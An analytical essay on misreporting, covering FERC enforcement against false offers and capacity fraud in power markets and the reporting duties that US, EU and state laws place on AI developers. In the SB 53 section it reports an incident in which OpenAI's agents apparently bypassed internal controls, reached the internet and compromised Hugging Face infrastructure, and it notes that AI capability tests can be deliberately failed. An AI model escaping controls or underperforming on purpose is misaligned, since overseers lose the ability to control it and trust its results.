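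A plant that burns 8 million BTU of gas per megawatt-hour spends $1,000 per megawatt-hour on fuel when gas costs $125 per million BTU. Gas usually costs a few dollars per million BTU, so offers this high mostly come during severe cold or a fuel shortage. An early check is valuable then, because one false offer could raise the price of a great deal of power. But there can also be little gas trading on those days, which leaves PJM with few prices to compare the offer with.

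### Who decides that an offer is wrong

PJM and the monitor must agree before a seller owes a penalty for breaking its fuel cost policy. PJM can act alone when an offer breaks the wider cost rules, but the monitor can never impose a penalty alone.

PJM argued that the monitor should not be able to file complaints against PJM with FERC. The monitor answers to PJM's board, and PJM said the board could not oversee both sides of a case. FERC disagreed in 2019, reasoning that PJM makes the final decision on whether a seller has complied, so the monitor can challenge that decision.

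The monitor had already done so over an offer made in January 2018. Tenaska Power Services managed the sales of Panda Brandywine, a plant that could burn gas or oil. The plant's fuel cost policy gave two ways to price gas, both based on trades. Neither could be used for 6 January, because the plant had bought no gas the day before and the electronic exchange ICE showed no suitable trades in time. Tenaska instead used offers to sell gas on ICE, which its sister company had recorded, and reported gas prices of $130 per million BTU for the first ten hours and $125 for the rest of the day.

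The monitor argued that the policy allowed neither figure, so Tenaska should have offered the plant on oil alone. Same-day gas offers on ICE that morning ranged from $115 to at least $999 per million BTU. If a generator could use any of those offers as its gas price, a plant that burns 8 million BTU per megawatt-hour could have reported a fuel cost anywhere from $920 to $7,992 per megawatt-hour. The monitor compared using offers this way to valuing a house at its asking price instead of its sale price.

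PJM sided with Tenaska. The policy's introduction allowed the seller to use independent quotes "under a set of defined market conditions." The policy never defined those conditions, but PJM thought they could reasonably include a day without trades. PJM also pointed out that a plant without a gas offer would have been in trouble if its oil had run out.

FERC's *Order Denying Complaint* (2019) accepted PJM's reading. Neither PJM nor the monitor had objected to the vague wording when they reviewed the policy. Any trader on ICE could have seen the offers, and the monitor had not shown that Tenaska's sister company had made them. The plant ran on oil in the end, so the gas figures had no direct effect on the market.

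The parties disagreed about what makes a cost verifiable. The monitor wanted anyone who applied the policy to the same data to get exactly the same number. FERC was satisfied that the quotes were real and available to others, although that does not explain why the seller picked one quote over another. FERC did give weight to Tenaska's choice of a quote from the low end, so a seller that had picked $999 might have lost. The case concerned a favourable reading of vague wording, and there was no finding of a false report. It shows that approving a method in advance does little to prevent disputes if the method does not cover the difficult days.

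### Quotes from a sister company

The dispute over affiliated companies returned in 2026. PJM's *Fuel Cost Policy (FCP) Updates Regarding Affilated Fuel Suppliers* (2025) warned that a fuel supplier might quote a plant in the same corporate group a price that does not reflect the market. If gas sells for $3 and the supplier charges $6, the plant's reported fuel cost rises from $24 to $48 per megawatt-hour.

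PJM and the monitor proposed adding a rule on this to PJM's manual. PJM's *Executive Summary Manual Changes* (2026) says that affiliated suppliers would have to base their quotes on a "transparent and verifiable methodology". PJM (2026) told members that no approved policy involved such a supplier, so the threat is hypothetical so far.

Carpenter (2026), in *Evaluating the Price, Not the Relationship*, presented Tenaska's case against the proposal. He described it as an automatic exclusion of affiliated quotes and argued that the replacement, such as a published index, might be a price at which nobody would sell. Tenaska wanted sellers to disclose the relationship and PJM to judge each price. The objection is reasonable for days with little trading, when an index may be out of date. But when buyer and seller share an owner, even a price at which the plant can buy is weak evidence of cost.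 PJM scheduled a committee vote for 24 September 2026.

### What the monitor can do, and what it has found

Monitoring Analytics reviews every fuel cost policy and has direct, confidential access to FERC, but it has no power to enforce the rules. If it finds credible evidence of a violation, it prepares a formal referral. After that, it investigates the matter further only if FERC's staff direct it to. A departure from an approved policy is much easier to prove than manipulation, which requires intent that the monitor has to infer from market data.

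The monitor says PJM's cost manual does not clearly or accurately describe the short-run cost of generating power, and it wants PJM to replace the manual. If the manual is wrong, some sellers may report the wrong cost even when they follow it.

In the first half of 2026, market power accounted for $7.57 of the average price per megawatt-hour, up from $5.75 a year earlier, according to Monitoring Analytics (2026). This increase made up about 9 percent of the rise in the price, far less than fuel or the charges that PJM's software adds when transmission lines are overloaded. These figures do not measure misreporting, because a seller that passes the three pivotal supplier test can openly bid above its cost.

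Penalty counts would be more direct evidence of how often PJM catches false offers, but Kelly's presentation on the 2026 rule change doesn't include the number of penalties, their total amount, or how many had turned into credits.

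## False reports of what power plants and customers can deliver

A system operator needs to know how much power each plant can produce and what that power costs, and it usually relies on the owner for both figures. Owners can gain by overstating or understating what a plant can deliver, depending on the situation.

A firm that is paid to be ready can profit by overstating what it can deliver. Suppose a market pays $50,000 a year for each megawatt of capacity, meaning power that will be available when demand is high. An owner who registers a plant at 110 megawatts when it can reach only 100 collects an extra $500,000 a year, and may never have to deliver the missing 10. Customers can also sell capacity, through demand response. A factory, for example, promises to use less power in an emergency, and the grid operator pays it for the promise. Companies called aggregators sign up customers and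 sell their combined reductions.

Some owners also earn money for power they don't produce. When a transmission line is full, a grid operator may pay a wind farm to shut down, based on the owner's forecast of its output. If the owner forecast 100 megawatts and the wind would have produced only 80, the owner is paid for 20 megawatts it could not have supplied. The operator can't check the forecast against output while the farm is shut down, but it can compare the two on days when the farm runs. Honest forecasts should be too low about as often as they are too high.

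A company can profit from understating what one plant can produce if the shortage raises the price its other plants receive. Suppose one company owns the hydro and coal plants from the three-plant example, and demand is 150 megawatts. The coal plant sets the price at $30. If the company falsely reports that the coal plant is out of order, the gas plant has to run instead and the price rises to $50. The company loses nothing on the coal plant, which was selling at cost, and its hydro plant earns an extra $2,000 an hour.

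### Telling a breakdown from an excuse

Mexico's market rules prohibit this kind of withholding, and the system operator must report suspected cases to the market monitor. But McRae notes that owners have many valid reasons to take a plant offline, including fuel shortages and emergency maintenance. A false excuse is therefore hard to tell from a real one, as when an employee calls in sick.

An owner rarely has to invent a fault to justify a shutdown, because an old plant often has some defect that needs repair, such as a leaking boiler tube. The owner decides whether to shut the plant down immediately or wait until the weekend. An inspector who finds the leak still doesn't know why the owner chose not to wait.

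Physical tests work much better against overstatement than understatement. A plant that can reach only 100 megawatts cannot produce 110 for an inspector, although the owner may be able to choose favourable conditions. For example, a gas turbine produces more power in cold air, so a test on a cool morning exaggerates what it can deliver on a hot afternoon. But an owner who wants a plant to fail a test can usually make it fail. Tests of what AI models can do have the same weakness.

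Outage statistics can show whether a plant breaks down suspiciously often, but only with a lot of data. Suppose an honest plant is out of order on 5 percent of days, and the regulator looks at 200 days when supply was tight. The regulator should expect about 10 days of outages. An owner who fakes another 5 brings the total to 15, but about 8 percent of honest plants would have 15 or more by chance, and a regulator that investigated every plant with that many would investigate them too. Real breakdowns often last several days, which makes high totals among honest plants even more common.

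The regulator also has to know the normal outage rate, which changes when plants run harder. Harvey, Hogan and Schatzki (2005), in *A Hazard Rate Analysis of Mirant’s Generating Plant Outages in California*, dealt with this by estimating a hazard rate, the chance that a plant still in operation will break down in the next period. They studied Mirant's plants during the California electricity crisis of 2000–2001, when fossil-fuel plants ran more than usual. Their model predicted that the extra use would push outages above the historical average, but the actual outage rates were significantly lower than predicted.

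This is evidence against widespread faking at Mirant, but it doesn't rule out a few well-timed false outages. High prices also give owners a reason to postpone maintenance and hurry repairs. If genuine outages fell as a result, some false ones could have gone unnoticed in the total.

The wider argument about California had started years earlier. Harvey and Hogan had written a long critique of Paul Joskow and Edward Kahn's assessment of market power. Joskow and Kahn (2001) replied in *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power* that the critique was unpersuasive and that Harvey and Hogan had applied their own arguments inconsistently. Economists who had studied the same market closely could not agree on how to recognise withholding, so a regulator would struggle to prove it against a single plant.

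Statistics are more useful for deciding where to look. FERC's staff screen electricity market data for signs of misconduct. In fiscal year 2025 the screens led to 1,920 reviews but only 36 inquiries and 10 referrals for investigation, according to *FERC Releases Enforcement Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The firm expects referrals from market monitors to remain a solid source of new cases.

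### Plants that could not deliver

Owners who receive capacity payments have a reason to hide breakdowns rather than invent them. Berkshire Power and the company that managed its plant hid maintenance work and the resulting outages from New England's grid operator between January 2008 and March 2011. According to FERC, both companies admitted the violations in a 2016 settlement. Berkshire repaid about $1 million plus interest, and the penalties totaled $2.03 million.

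In a smaller case from New England, a company called Green Mountain admitted that it had failed to report outages properly and had given the operator false or misleading information about them, according to JD Supra's *Avoiding Enforcement Risk*. It agreed to return $94,833 and pay a $32,500 penalty.

AES, which owned gas plants at Alamitos and Redondo Beach in southern California, overstated how much its units could produce. California's grid operator keeps a file of every unit's maximum output, and owners must base that figure on the unit's physical characteristics. Between June 2018 and May 2020, eight of AES's twelve units consistently failed to reach their listed maximum. AES still offered the full amount to the market and sold capacity that the units could not reasonably provide.

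The evidence against AES came mainly from the units' past output. A shortfall on one day proves little, but a unit that never reaches its registered maximum in two years probably can't. FERC's enforcement staff also had evidence suggesting that AES knew, or should have known, that some units would fall short. This evidence makes the registered figures misreports, but it doesn't prove fraud. AES accepted the facts in a 2023 settlement without admitting or denying the violations. It returned $2.97 million and paid a penalty of $3.03 million.

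### Customers who had never agreed

Philip Mango founded Ketchup Caddy to sell a car accessory and later used the company to sell demand response to MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024) describes how he did it.

In 2018 an acquaintance told Mango about another company that was enrolling customers in MISO's programme without asking them. Mango recalled him saying there were "no repercussions, only profit." Mango's friend Todd Meinershagen, a programmer, spent about a year building a tool to collect customers' data from the website of Ameren, an Illinois utility. Mango then registered some of those customers with MISO. He contacted no potential customers before the first auction, and he let Meinershagen believe that he was signing them up.

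MISO asked for evidence that each customer could reduce its use, but its rules at the time allowed a "mock test" instead of a real one. Meinershagen searched the data for one- or two-hour periods when a customer's consumption had happened to fall, and graphed the drops. Mango submitted the graphs, knowing that the customers would not respond if MISO called on them. Even accurate graphs would not have shown whether the customers would cut their use on request.

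MISO rejected some registrations because another company had already enrolled the same customers, but it approved many others. Ketchup Caddy sold 211 megawatts in the 2019 auction, 303 in 2020 and 372 in 2021. It received weekly payments until October 2021, when MISO removed it from the market.

An anonymous tip to MISO's hotline exposed the scheme, and MISO passed the tip to FERC. Ketchup Caddy did not respond to FERC's charges, so FERC treated the undisputed facts as true. Mango also admitted in testimony that a reasonable person would conclude that the company's activities were illegal. The false statements and the intent are therefore much better established than in most enforcement cases.

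Mango and Meinershagen each received just over $500,000. Other sellers lost far more, because the fictitious capacity lowered the auction price. MISO's market monitor reran the three auctions without that capacity, and FERC's staff used the results to estimate the loss at $17.6 million. Meinershagen had settled in 2022 and given up his share of the profits. In December 2024 FERC ordered Mango to repay $506,502 plus interest and imposed penalties of $1.5 million on him and $25 million on the company.

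FERC penalised both Ketchup Caddy and Voltus for registering customers without their knowledge or consent. Certrec's *FERC Issued Civil Penalty* summarises the Voltus case, which is from January 2025.

A real test would probably have exposed Ketchup Caddy in its first year, since customers who had never heard of the company could not have followed its instructions. In November 2025 FERC accepted new MISO rules for real power tests of demand response, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Market Policy*, a law firm's blog. Such tests cost more than graphs, because a factory must interrupt its work, but they check whether customers can deliver the reductions that the operator is paying for.

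### Savings that no meter can measure

Tests and meters work less well when a seller promises that customers will use less than they otherwise would. A steel mill that uses 80 megawatts during an emergency may have cut its use by 20, or may have planned to use 80 all along. The grid operator can measure the 80 megawatts but has to estimate what the mill would have used if it hadn't been asked to cut back.

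Big River Steel, an Arkansas steel mill, took part in MISO's demand response programme, sponsored by its utility, Entergy Arkansas. According to RTO Insider's *FERC Office of Enforcement*, the mill failed for years to reduce its consumption. In 2023 the mill agreed to return $15.9 million and pay a $6 million penalty, and Entergy returned another $5 million. Neither company admitted or denied a violation.

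American Efficient, a company in Durham, North Carolina, sold savings that are even harder to measure. PJM and MISO let companies earn capacity payments for energy efficiency, such as from efficient light bulbs. If a million bulbs each save 10 watts when demand is highest, the grid needs 10 megawatts less. But if shoppers would have bought the same bulbs anyway, paying a company for those 10 megawatts doesn't reduce demand any further.

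FERC (2026) found that American Efficient paid retailers and manufacturers pennies or fractions of a penny for sales data, then claimed the savings from those sales as its own, although it had not helped produce them. FERC concluded that the company had committed fraud for more than ten years. In April 2026, FERC ordered American Efficient and its affiliates to return $410 million plus interest, nearly all of it to PJM, and to pay a $722 million penalty.

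FERC's case against American Efficient depends more on contracts and on what caused the energy savings than on whether the bulbs were sold. FERC decided that the company neither owned nor legally controlled the savings it sold and that its programme was not designed to reduce energy use, according to National Law Review's *FERC Imposes $1.1 Billion Penalty for Alleged ‘Brazen’ Capacity Market Fraud* (2026). The market rules required sellers to own the savings or have contractual authority over them, according to Mondaq's *What Regulators Can't See*.

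American Efficient argues that FERC misunderstood its contracts and measurement methods, and that PJM approved its participation more than 30 times, according to Carolina Journal's *Durham energy firm files bankruptcy after $1.1B FERC fraud order*. Those approvals help the company more if PJM understood the payments to retailers when it gave them, because the dispute then looks more like one over a favourable definition. The case looks more like omission or fraud if the company concealed how little the payments achieved.

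No court has yet settled this. If a company does not pay within 60 days, FERC must ask a federal district court to enforce the penalty, and the court examines the facts and the law afresh. American Efficient had already argued that the procedure violated its right to a jury trial. A district court refused to block the case, ruling that this fresh review probably made the procedure constitutional, according to Steptoe's *District Court Rules That FERC Enforcement Proceedings Do Not Violate the Constitutional*.

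American Efficient filed for bankruptcy in July 2026 (Sorg, 2026, *North Carolina Energy Company Accused of Fraud Files for Bankruptcy*). In a further dispute during the bankruptcy, PJM refused to hand over $800,000 in interest. A judge declined in October to sanction PJM for the refusal (Geoghegan, 2026, *Grid Operator Defeats American Efficient's Ch. 11 Sanction Bid*).

### Whether the penalties were large enough

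A firm that must give up its gain G and pay a fine F when penalized can still profit from lying, on average, if the chance of a penalty is below G / (G + F). The table applies this formula to the six cases, using the amount FERC told each firm to return as G.

| Case | Status of the violation | Gain to return | Penalty | Chance of a penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketchup Caddy | Found by FERC, facts undisputed | $1.03 million | $26.5 million | 4% |
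| Berkshire Power | Admitted | $1.01 million | $2.03 million | 33% |
| American Efficient | Found by FERC, disputed | $410 million | $722 million | 36% |
| AES | Neither admitted nor denied | $2.97 million | $3.03 million | 50% |
| Big River Steel (mill only) | Neither admitted nor denied | $15.9 million | $6 million | 73% |
| Green Mountain | Admitted | $0.09 million | $0.03 million | 74% |

FERC would have to catch and penalise between a third and three-quarters of misreports like those in the four fully settled cases to make them unprofitable. Nobody knows the real share, but Berkshire hid its outages for more than three years. The formula leaves out legal costs and reputational damage, and firms that settle presumably pay less than they would if they fought and lost.

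FERC doesn't set its penalties with this formula. The law allows it to fine a firm up to $1 million per violation per day, adjusted for inflation, and requires it to consider how serious the violation was and what the firm did to remedy it. Ketchup Caddy probably can't pay its $25 million penalty, since the company brought its two owners about $1 million, so the penalty may deter less than its size suggests.

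All six cases concern firms that took money for something they could not deliver or, in FERC's view, did not deliver. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, when FERC's chairman asked enforcement staff for their main lesson in November 2025, they said this was common to many of their recent cases. None of the six involves a faked breakdown, but that is only weak evidence that owners seldom fake breakdowns, because such fakery is much harder to prove.

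## What the law requires AI developers to report

FERC could punish AES for overstating what its gas units could produce because California's grid operator already had a rule on how owners must set those figures. AI developers had no comparable duties until late 2023. The US federal government imposed the first ones, which lasted less than fifteen months. The European Union and three US states impose the remaining duties, which differ most in who may check a developer's reports.

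### The federal rules that ended in 2025

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, published in the Federal Register (2023), instructed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing very large models or intended to. These companies had to report their training plans, who held the finished models' parameters, and how they protected those parameters from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get a model to do something dangerous. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

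Under the order's provisional thresholds, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They also applied to computing clusters whose chips could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Commerce could therefore have checked the two kinds of report against each other, for example by asking the owner of such a cluster why nobody had declared a large model trained on it.

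The Commerce Department sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, and in September it proposed to collect reports every quarter. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have required each report to cover the past quarter and any plans for the next six months. Companies would also have had to answer the department's questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. A company that no longer met the conditions for reporting would have had to keep filing until it had confirmed in seven quarterly reports that nothing had changed. This would have made omission riskier, because a company hiding another large training run would have had to lie in writing rather than stay silent.

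The department also had strong powers to check what companies reported. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows the government to inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony. Wilfully refusing to comply can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Knowingly making a false statement to the federal government is a separate crime, with a sentence of up to five years.

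President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had made the proposal final. No general duty has replaced it. In September 2026 the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported that no broad federal law obliges AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused harm. Some general laws still apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its products are.

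A newer executive order, from June 2026, gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Officials with access can test the model themselves, but they cannot learn from the tests how much compute went into it.

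### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to report training compute itself. Under Article 52, a developer whose model meets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks and include the information needed to show that the model meets it. The developer can argue in the same notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

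Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation that covers how they trained the model, how long training took, and how much compute and energy it used. They must keep the documentation up to date and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents without undue delay.

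Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. If that isn't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts to do this and require access to the model, including its source code.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One of the offences is supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a request. The Commission can impose a fine for negligence without proving fraud, so a developer that gives a wrong compute figure because nobody checked the logs could be fined, although the Commission's guidelines allow some error in the estimate.

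The reporting duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose these fines until August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

### The missing training-data summaries

Article 53 also requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, using the Commission's template. Copyright holders want these summaries to find out whether a developer has used their work. Privacy regulators want to know whether a model was trained on sensitive personal data.

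*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) reported that the leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, had not published the required summary of their training data. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about their data, which fell far short of the template. The study, which Mozilla supported, found only five summaries to assess, mostly from open-source developers. Four met the Act's standard, with the best being for Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI project, and the one for Microsoft's Phi model did not.

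Some of the missing summaries may have been lawful, because developers had extra time for older models, but that extension did not cover models released after August 2025. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty existed but the Commission could not enforce it. Their count comes from that year, so it doesn't show what developers have done since fines became possible.

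Under the broad definition of misreporting, a missing summary is an omission, and it is much easier to prove than a false statement. The Commission can look at a developer's website to see that it published nothing. To prove that a published summary is false, the Commission has to find out what the developer trained on, which may mean searching enormous collections of data.

A developer with something to hide can still be safer publishing no summary. Suppose it trained a model on pirated books. If its summary lists only licensed books, an author who later obtains the training records in a lawsuit can show that the developer lied. If it published no summary, the author can use the records to prove only the copying. Until August 2026 the Commission could not fine the developer in either case, so it risked little by publishing nothing. A vague paragraph is also less risky than a detailed false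 one, because what it says may be true. Any dispute would then be about how much detail the template requires.

Outsiders could spot these omissions because OpenAI and Google have models on the market. If a company failed to give notice of an unreleased model that had just passed 10^25 FLOP, nobody outside the company would know.

### What California makes developers publish

California relies more on public documents. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or have started to. The count includes later training that modifies the model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The law requires four main kinds of report:

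- A large developer publishes a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It then has to follow that framework.
- Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report when it releases a new model. Large ones must include summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part.
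- A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It does so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses itself.
- Every frontier developer reports a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

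None of these documents has to include the training compute. A developer that calculates 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP for its largest model can conclude that the law doesn't apply to it, and SB 53 doesn't require it to show anyone the calculation. The legislature seems to have been aware of the problem, because the state's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the definitions each year and must consider whether people outside the company could verify that a model is covered.

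SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can still break the law. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

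SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its fines apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million that lied about its model's catastrophic risks would break the law but face no fine under SB 53.

SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services power to inspect a developer's records or test its models. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Attorney General could use that text to help win a case, but only after someone suspects a false statement.

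The definition of a critical safety incident is open to interpretation. In July 2026, according to CNA, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI company. If an incident like this injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage, a developer has to report it only if the model used deception to get around the developer's controls, the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and it happened outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer could decide, in good faith or for convenience, that its incident fails one of these conditions, and the state would then have no report to question.

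SB 53 does not include two schemes proposed in other Californian bills in 2025. As introduced, SB 813 proposed that private bodies approved by the Attorney General certify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency.

### New York's deadlines and Illinois's auditors

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. She also announced that the Attorney General can seek penalties for missing reports and false statements, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

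Law firms describe the scope of the New York law differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the New York law covers only models that cost more than $100 million in compute and counts a risk as catastrophic at 100 deaths or injuries. Those figures match the bill the legislature passed in 2025, but New York has since amended the law. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the amended version as using the same basic template as California's, so the $100 million condition is probably out of date.

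Illinois went further in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in the US. The act otherwise uses much of California's wording, including its thresholds and its ban on false statements. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it occurred.

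The audits start in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer must let the auditor see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. A lead auditor must sign the report.

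The Act partly protects against the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the Gujarat plants did under the old system. The section on audits doesn't provide for random assignment of auditors, compulsory rotation or a second team to repeat some of the auditor's work.

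The state has to rely heavily on this auditor because it may see less than the auditor does. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer can still make the permitted redactions.

The Act requires the audit to cover only the section that contains the framework, the published reports and the ban on false statements, although Levi and colleagues describe it as a check on compliance with the Act's obligations. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so an auditor could approve a developer without establishing whether it had reported every incident. A developer that puts its training compute at less than 10^26 FLOP never has to hire an auditor.

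A large developer that makes a false statement or skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. From January 2027, large developers must also file a yearly statement of who owns them and whom the state can contact. An earlier version of the Illinois bill set a penalty of $1,000 for each day that false information in this statement went uncorrected, but it contained no penalty for an auditor who signed a false report.

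| Regime | Main reports | Deadlines | Who can check | Maximum penalty for a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules, 2023 to January 2025 | Training plans, security, test results, computing clusters | Quarterly under the 2024 proposal | Commerce Department, with inspections and sworn testimony | Five years in prison if knowingly false |
| EU AI Act | Notice at 10^25 FLOP, technical documentation, training-data summary, serious incidents | Two weeks for the notice | Commission and experts it appoints | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
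| California SB 53 | Risk framework, transparency reports, internal-use risks, incidents | At release; every three months; 15 days for incidents | No inspector; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety protocols, incidents | 72 hours for incidents | Oversight office; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California, plus ownership and contacts | 72 hours for incidents; yearly audit from 2028 | Auditor hired by the developer; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million |

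### Employees who report their employer

An anonymous tip exposed Ketchup Caddy, and a tip may be the most likely way to uncover a false report in a state with no inspectors. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing or silencing a covered employee who tells the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

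Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous complaints and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share the complaints with their directors and officers each quarter, except for any that accuse the recipient. Illinois requires a similar channel and protects people who report to its Attorney General or emergency management agency.

Both states define covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That clearly includes a safety researcher who sees managers rewrite a risk assessment, but it may not include an engineer who runs the data centre and knows that the company has understated its training compute. Employees who know about chips might be the only ones able to detect a false compute count. Both states' general whistleblower laws still apply to employees outside the special protections.

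The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, without limiting the protection to safety staff.

### The White House accord

The newest American commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety that initially contained no deadlines. The White House announced the first ones on 3 December, as Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported:

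- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for making sure that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. It will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance with the accord.

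None of these deadlines is for a report to the government, and the accord has no penalties for missing them, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). A company that hires an auditor a year before Illinois requires one may still learn something useful about its own controls. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a false public claim of compliance as deceptive, but it would be acting under consumer protection law, not the accord.

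Auditing firms have pressed for rules on auditors. Desai (2026), the head of one such firm, wrote in *Schellman CEO* of a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who would audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also makes the commercial argument that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both pieces come from businesses that sell audits and would probably gain from rules that exclude cheaper competitors. The concern is still reasonable, given what happened with cheap audits in Gujarat.

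### Trade secrets and the burden of reporting

Developers' two main objections to reporting duties are that the reports could reveal secrets and that following several sets of rules costs too much.

The secrecy objection has already changed Illinois's SB 315. Legislators amended the bill after hearing concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the safety group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who may act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Legislators also delayed the start date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits.

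The need for secrecy is a stronger reason not to publish information than not to give it to a regulator in confidence. Competitors could learn from a detailed public list of data sources, and hackers from a description of a model's security. The Commerce Department planned to keep everything that developers submitted under its 2024 proposal confidential. California exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from public records requests. Illinois does the same for unredacted audit reports, so it is hard to see why developers should be able to withhold parts of those reports from the Attorney General. The best reason is probably that a state agency could have a leak or a break-in, but the state could reduce that risk by reading the report on the developer's premises, as the auditor may have to.

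Blankvoort and colleagues answer the objection about cost by arguing that if small teams managed to publish good training-data summaries, well-funded companies could too. This is convincing on cost but less so on secrecy, because a developer that already shares its data openly reveals nothing more by summarising it. A company that treats its choice of data as a competitive advantage has more to lose, and the AI Act partly accounts for this by asking for a summary that is broad in scope but not technically detailed.

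Critics of the federal rules also questioned whom they covered. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to Commerce's use of compute thresholds. The state laws add a revenue test, so a company with revenue below $500 million avoids the most expensive duties even if it trains a very large model.

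The Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork. Extensive borrowing among the three states has reduced the variation, but a developer still has to meet different deadlines for the same incident. A federal standard could reduce this duplication in California and Illinois. California lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that the state has accepted as equivalent or stricter. Illinois has a similar provision, but the federal standard must also require independent audits, so one limited to incident reports would not qualify.

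## How training compute is counted, and how much room the count leaves

Many of these duties depend on a number that the developer calculates itself, using one of the two methods that Erben and colleagues compared.

### Counting operations or counting chips

A developer can count operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model has P parameters and trains on D tokens, its training compute C in FLOP is roughly

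C ≈ 6 × P × D

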